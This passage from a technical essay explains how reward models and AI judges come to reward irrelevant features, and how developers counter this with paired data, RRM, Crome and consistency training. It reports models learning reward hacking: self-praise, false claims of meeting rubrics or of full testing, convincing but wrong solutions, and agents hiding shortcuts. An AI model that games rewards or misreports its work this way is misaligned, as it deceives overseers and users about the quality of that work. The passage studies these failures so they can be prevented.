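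The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. On the instruction tasks, it learned to use particular words around step 116 and to praise itself around step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to exploit a feature sooner if that feature already tends to accompany good answers, and the six runs fit that pattern. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the rubric alone and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by an AI judge, the model that had learned self-praise on the instruction tasks scored higher than the model trained without the bonus (10.5 versus 8.5).

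The same thing can happen when nobody adds a bias. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the required explanation. The researchers picked out answers with such claims and had a model regrade them, telling it to give no credit for the claims alone and to quote supporting text. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Requiring quotations may also have made the grading stricter in general, so the claims may not account for the whole drop.

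*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B on its own verdicts about its solutions to school mathematics problems. The pass rate rose in three of the five runs. In one of these, it rose from 65% to 81%, while the share of solutions that were correct stayed at about 24%. A different judge, Qwen3-4B, also accepted 62% of the wrong solutions in that run after Gemma's training, up from 35%, so adding a second judge would not have solved the problem. The researchers then used a verifier that solved each problem without seeing the model's solution. Its pass rate stayed very close to the true accuracy, but accuracy did not reliably improve, and fell slightly in two of three runs.

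### How an irrelevant feature earns weight

Reward models usually learn from the pairwise loss introduced earlier, $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big)$, where people preferred response $y_a$ to $y_b$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference in scores into the model's estimated probability of that preference. The loss contains no information about why people preferred $y_a$. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) points out that if 80% of the preferred responses are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time just by counting words.

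Suppose a reward model scores code patches as $r=aq+bc$, where $q=1$ if the patch passes the model's own rough check of whether it works, and $c=1$ if the author claims that the patch is "fully tested". The people who labelled 1,000 pairs of patches cared only about whether the patches worked, but careful authors made the claim more often.

| The two patches | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One passes the check and has the claim, the other has neither | 740 | People preferred the one with both in 720 |
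| One passes the check, the other has the claim | 260 | People preferred the one that passes in 180 |

The loss is lowest when $a+b=\ln(720/20)$ and $a-b=\ln(180/80)$, so $a=2.20$ and $b=1.39$. The claim gets well over half as much weight as passing the check, although it does nothing to make a patch work. It gets this weight because the check is imperfect and the claim is further evidence of which patch is better. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the same mechanism with length in place of the claim. Length had no effect on people's preferences, but the reward model still gave it weight because length was correlated with good content, which the model could measure only roughly.

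The reward model's weight on the claim fits its data. In these pairs, the claim multiplies the odds that a patch is the better one by four, and $\ln 4$ is 1.39. The weight becomes a mistake when the score is used as a reward, because the model being trained can add the claim to any patch. Once every patch has the claim, it is no longer evidence that a patch is better, but the reward model still adds 1.39 to the score.

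GRPO can make even a small weight $b$ matter. Suppose a model writes eight patches that all pass the check and adds the claim to two of them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives those two a training weight of +1.73 and the others −0.58. These values would be the same if $b$ were 0.01, because $b$ cancels out. In most groups the patches also differ in quality, which reduces the influence of a small $b$, but $b$ has its full effect whenever the patches would otherwise get the same score.

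### Pairs that isolate one feature

A developer can weaken the link between the claim and the preferred patch by adding pairs to the training data. The simplest kind shows the same patch with and without the claim and labels the two versions a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest when $\Delta=0$. Adding 1,000 of these pairs to the example reduces $b$ from 1.39 to about 0.33, while $a$ falls only from 2.20 to about 2.07. With 10,000 ties, $b$ is about 0.04. It does not reach zero because the original pairs still favour the claim.

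Liu and colleagues added training pairs without having to list the irrelevant features. They matched each question with answers taken from other questions in the data. If only one answer in a pair belonged to the question, they labeled it the winner, and if neither did, they labeled the pair a tie. An answer from a random question is about as likely to be long or confident as the answer it loses to, so those features stop predicting the winner.

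This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers, from 80.6% to 84.2%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers, the average length of the chosen answers fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770. Removing the ties made little difference. Models trained on the resulting rewards did slightly better on one benchmark and slightly worse on another, so most of the benefit seems to come from pairs in which a relevant answer beats an off-topic one.

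Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, added pairs that differ mainly in a relevant feature. Their method, Crome, has a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. For the shop's patch, the rewrite could delete the line that rejects a second request and keep everything else, including the claim of full testing. Crome also places pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labels them ties. (The published formula for the combined loss has an extra minus sign that would push tied answers apart, but the text makes the intention clear.)

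The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B with the same original data.

| Training method | All categories | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, Crome's overall lead over RRM was only 1.1 points. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of irrelevant features and Crome as strengthening that of relevant ones, though Crome's ties also weaken the influence of irrelevant features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead tries to separate the two kinds of feature inside the reward model and filter out the irrelevant ones.

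Developers can use similar methods to train AI judges that write out their verdicts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* covers 12 biases, including the effect of a note that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. The researchers generated worse answers that contained a biasing feature and trained judges to prefer the better answers. They report less bias with little loss of general ability. A developer who copies this method should check that it doesn't overcorrect. For example, if the claim of full testing appeared only in losing patches, a judge could learn to penalise authors who had really tested their work. *FairJudge* (2026) instead trains the judge to prefer a verdict that follows the rubric over a biased verdict on the same material. It then rewards the judge for reaching the same conclusion when it scores answers separately and when it compares them.

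### Consistency training

Consistency training takes the comparison made in a paired test and uses it to change the model. For the shop's judge, it would work as follows:

1. The judge reads the case file without the earlier score and gives its verdict and reasons.
2. The software adds an earlier score to the file.
3. Training makes the judge more likely to give its original answer when it reads the altered file.
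4. The software repeats this with many patches and with both high and low scores.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested the method on chat models. They used questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion, and harmful requests disguised as something else. In one version, the model answers the clean prompt and then trains to give that answer, $y$, to the altered prompt, by minimising

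$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid \text{altered prompt}).$$

The other version trains the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It reduces the squared distance between the activations that the two prompts produce, but only over the text that both prompts end with.

The two versions worked about equally well against wrong suggestions. With Gemma 2 2B, the researchers first copied the signals from the clean prompt directly into the model as it read the altered one, which raised the share of questions on which it resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training the model to produce those signals itself raised the share to 64%. Because the target answers come from the model's current version, they are as good as the model can produce. Training on answers from an older model usually gave worse results on these questions.

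Training on answers was much more effective against disguised harmful requests than training on internal signals. It reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark. But the model trained on answers responded to only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 88.3% for the model trained on internal signals. The training examples included only requests that the model should refuse, so the model may have learned to refuse more often as well as to ignore the disguise.

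A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. If consistency training worked perfectly, added context would never change a verdict, even for the better. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, for example, the expert's note corrected some of the judges' wrong verdicts. Consistency training would remove those corrections, and the judge would repeat any mistake it made on the clean file. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only harmful requests that the model had refused in their plain form.

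When an earlier score is stored in its own field, training a judge to ignore it can at best work as well as deleting the field. Training is more useful for text that the software can't safely remove, such as a comment in the patch claiming that a senior engineer has approved it.

### A preference that passes through the scores

A judge's prompt can affect the model it trains even if that model never sees the prompt. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of invented words or of numbers. In half the experiments, the judge was a copy of the student model with a prompt that said, for example, that it loved sloths. In the other half, the researchers had fine-tuned the copy to have such a preference. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge assigned to its text, and the researchers used GRPO to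 train the student on these scores for 80 steps. The lists were not allowed to include the animals' names.

For comparison, the researchers trained another student from the same starting point under a judge that preferred a different animal, such as lemurs. They then tested how strongly each student favoured "sloth" over "lemur" in 40 statements of preference. If $m$ is the average difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, the measure of transfer is

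$$S=\tfrac12\big(\Delta m_{\text{sloth judge}}-\Delta m_{\text{lemur judge}}\big),$$

where $\Delta m$ is the change during training. Pairing the runs cancels changes that have nothing to do with the animals.

The judge's preference transferred to the student in 18 of 46 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals. The average $S$ in those 18 was 0.035, so the relative probability of the two names differed between the students by a factor of about 1.07. If one student gave both names equal probability, the other would favour the judge's animal by about 52 to 48. This average overstates the typical effect because it includes only the successful combinations. The researchers sampled the students' answers in 12 combinations. The chosen animal changed in two of them, but neither result was reliable after correction for multiple tests.

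The transfer happened through the scores. It disappeared in two combinations when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. Replacing the scores with ranks, also in two combinations, made no detectable difference, so the order of the lists was enough to produce the transfer.

It is less clear that the judge's preference caused the effect. The prompts about loving sloths and loving lemurs also name different animals, and the name alone could affect how probable the judge finds other text. The researchers therefore wrote matched prompts that named both animals in the same places, such as "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the reverse. With these prompts, the trace of the preference in the judges' scores fell to a fifth or less of its previous size. Across two combinations and 48 pairs of students, $S$ was 0.018 (p = 0.057), so the experiment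 did not establish that the preference alone passes from judge to student. When the researchers changed "love" to "hate" in the original prompts, students still moved towards the animal named in their judge's prompt in three of the six combinations tested.

For a developer, a stray word in a judge's prompt matters as much as a stated preference. A favoured company's name in a reward model's prompt might slightly affect which answers the reward model ranks first, and inspecting the trained model's answers might not reveal this. The risk looks lower when the judge and the student are different models. Kim and Choi did not establish transfer with judges from the other model family, or in 16 tests with larger judges. They used the probability of a text as its score, while most AI judges assess whether an answer is good, so the size of the effect could be quite different in ordinary training.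 Developers can avoid having to estimate it by deleting unnecessary words from the judge's prompt.

### What courts cannot do

A court can choose its fact-finders and instruct them, but it cannot retrain them. Lawyers or the judge may question potential jurors, and the judge can dismiss anyone who seems unable to be impartial. This screening relies heavily on what the jurors say about themselves, whereas a developer can test AI judges before choosing one. Trial judges take courses and gain experience, but they seldom learn for certain whether a verdict was right. A developer can train an AI judge on thousands of cases with and without an inadmissible confession, correcting it whenever the confession changes its judgment, but no court could do this with a juror.

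Retraining is also harder to challenge than a ruling on evidence. When a trial judge excludes a confession, the lawyers know what the jury did not hear and can appeal. Someone who disputes a retrained AI judge's verdict can't see from the prompt what the model has learned to ignore. The developer would need to keep the training pairs and the results of paired tests so that people could challenge what the model was trained to ignore.

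### Removing the reason for self-praise

Sanchirico's argument that evidence should give people a reason to behave well applies directly to rewards. In the patch example, the claim "fully tested" earns 1.39 points and a working patch earns 2.20, so a model can get most of the reward for a working patch without fixing anything. If the claim earns nothing, the model can raise its score only by writing patches that pass the check.

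A judge grading a fixed set of patches would lose a little accuracy by ignoring self-praise, because careful authors include it more often. In training, that loss is temporary, because a model rewarded for self-praise would soon add it to every patch, and it would stop indicating quality. A reward that ignores self-praise doesn't remove an existing habit, because it neither encourages nor discourages it, but a small penalty for unnecessary length might.

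A reward model that lowers the score when an agent admits to a shortcut gives the agent a reason to hide the shortcut. The score should instead depend on whether the agent took the shortcut, which the tests or the code may reveal.

### Features that training misses or removes

Training a reward model on pairs with and without a claim of testing teaches it to ignore that claim, but may not teach it to ignore a confident tone or a flattering remark. A model trained with that reward model will learn to use whichever irrelevant features still raise its reward. Crome provides some evidence that a reward model can learn to ignore features its training did not target. It was more accurate than the other two methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change that should not affect an answer's quality, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text, although its training had not targeted any of them. However, Crome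 uses a list of relevant features instead of irrelevant ones, so it depends on the language model that writes the list. The 23 changes were also fixed in advance, while a model under training keeps adapting to the reward.

Training a reward model to ignore irrelevant information can also teach it to ignore useful information. RRM's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, even as its overall accuracy rose. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features matter less in mathematics and code. That might explain why the method didn't help there, but not why it lowered accuracy. Crome improved accuracy in the same category, so the loss is not inevitable.

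Whether a feature is irrelevant can also depend on the case. Some earlier scores add evidence and others only repeat it, so a judge trained to ignore all of them would disregard some useful evidence. A developer who deletes the scores from the prompt can restore them by editing a template, but a judge trained to ignore them would need more training to use them again.
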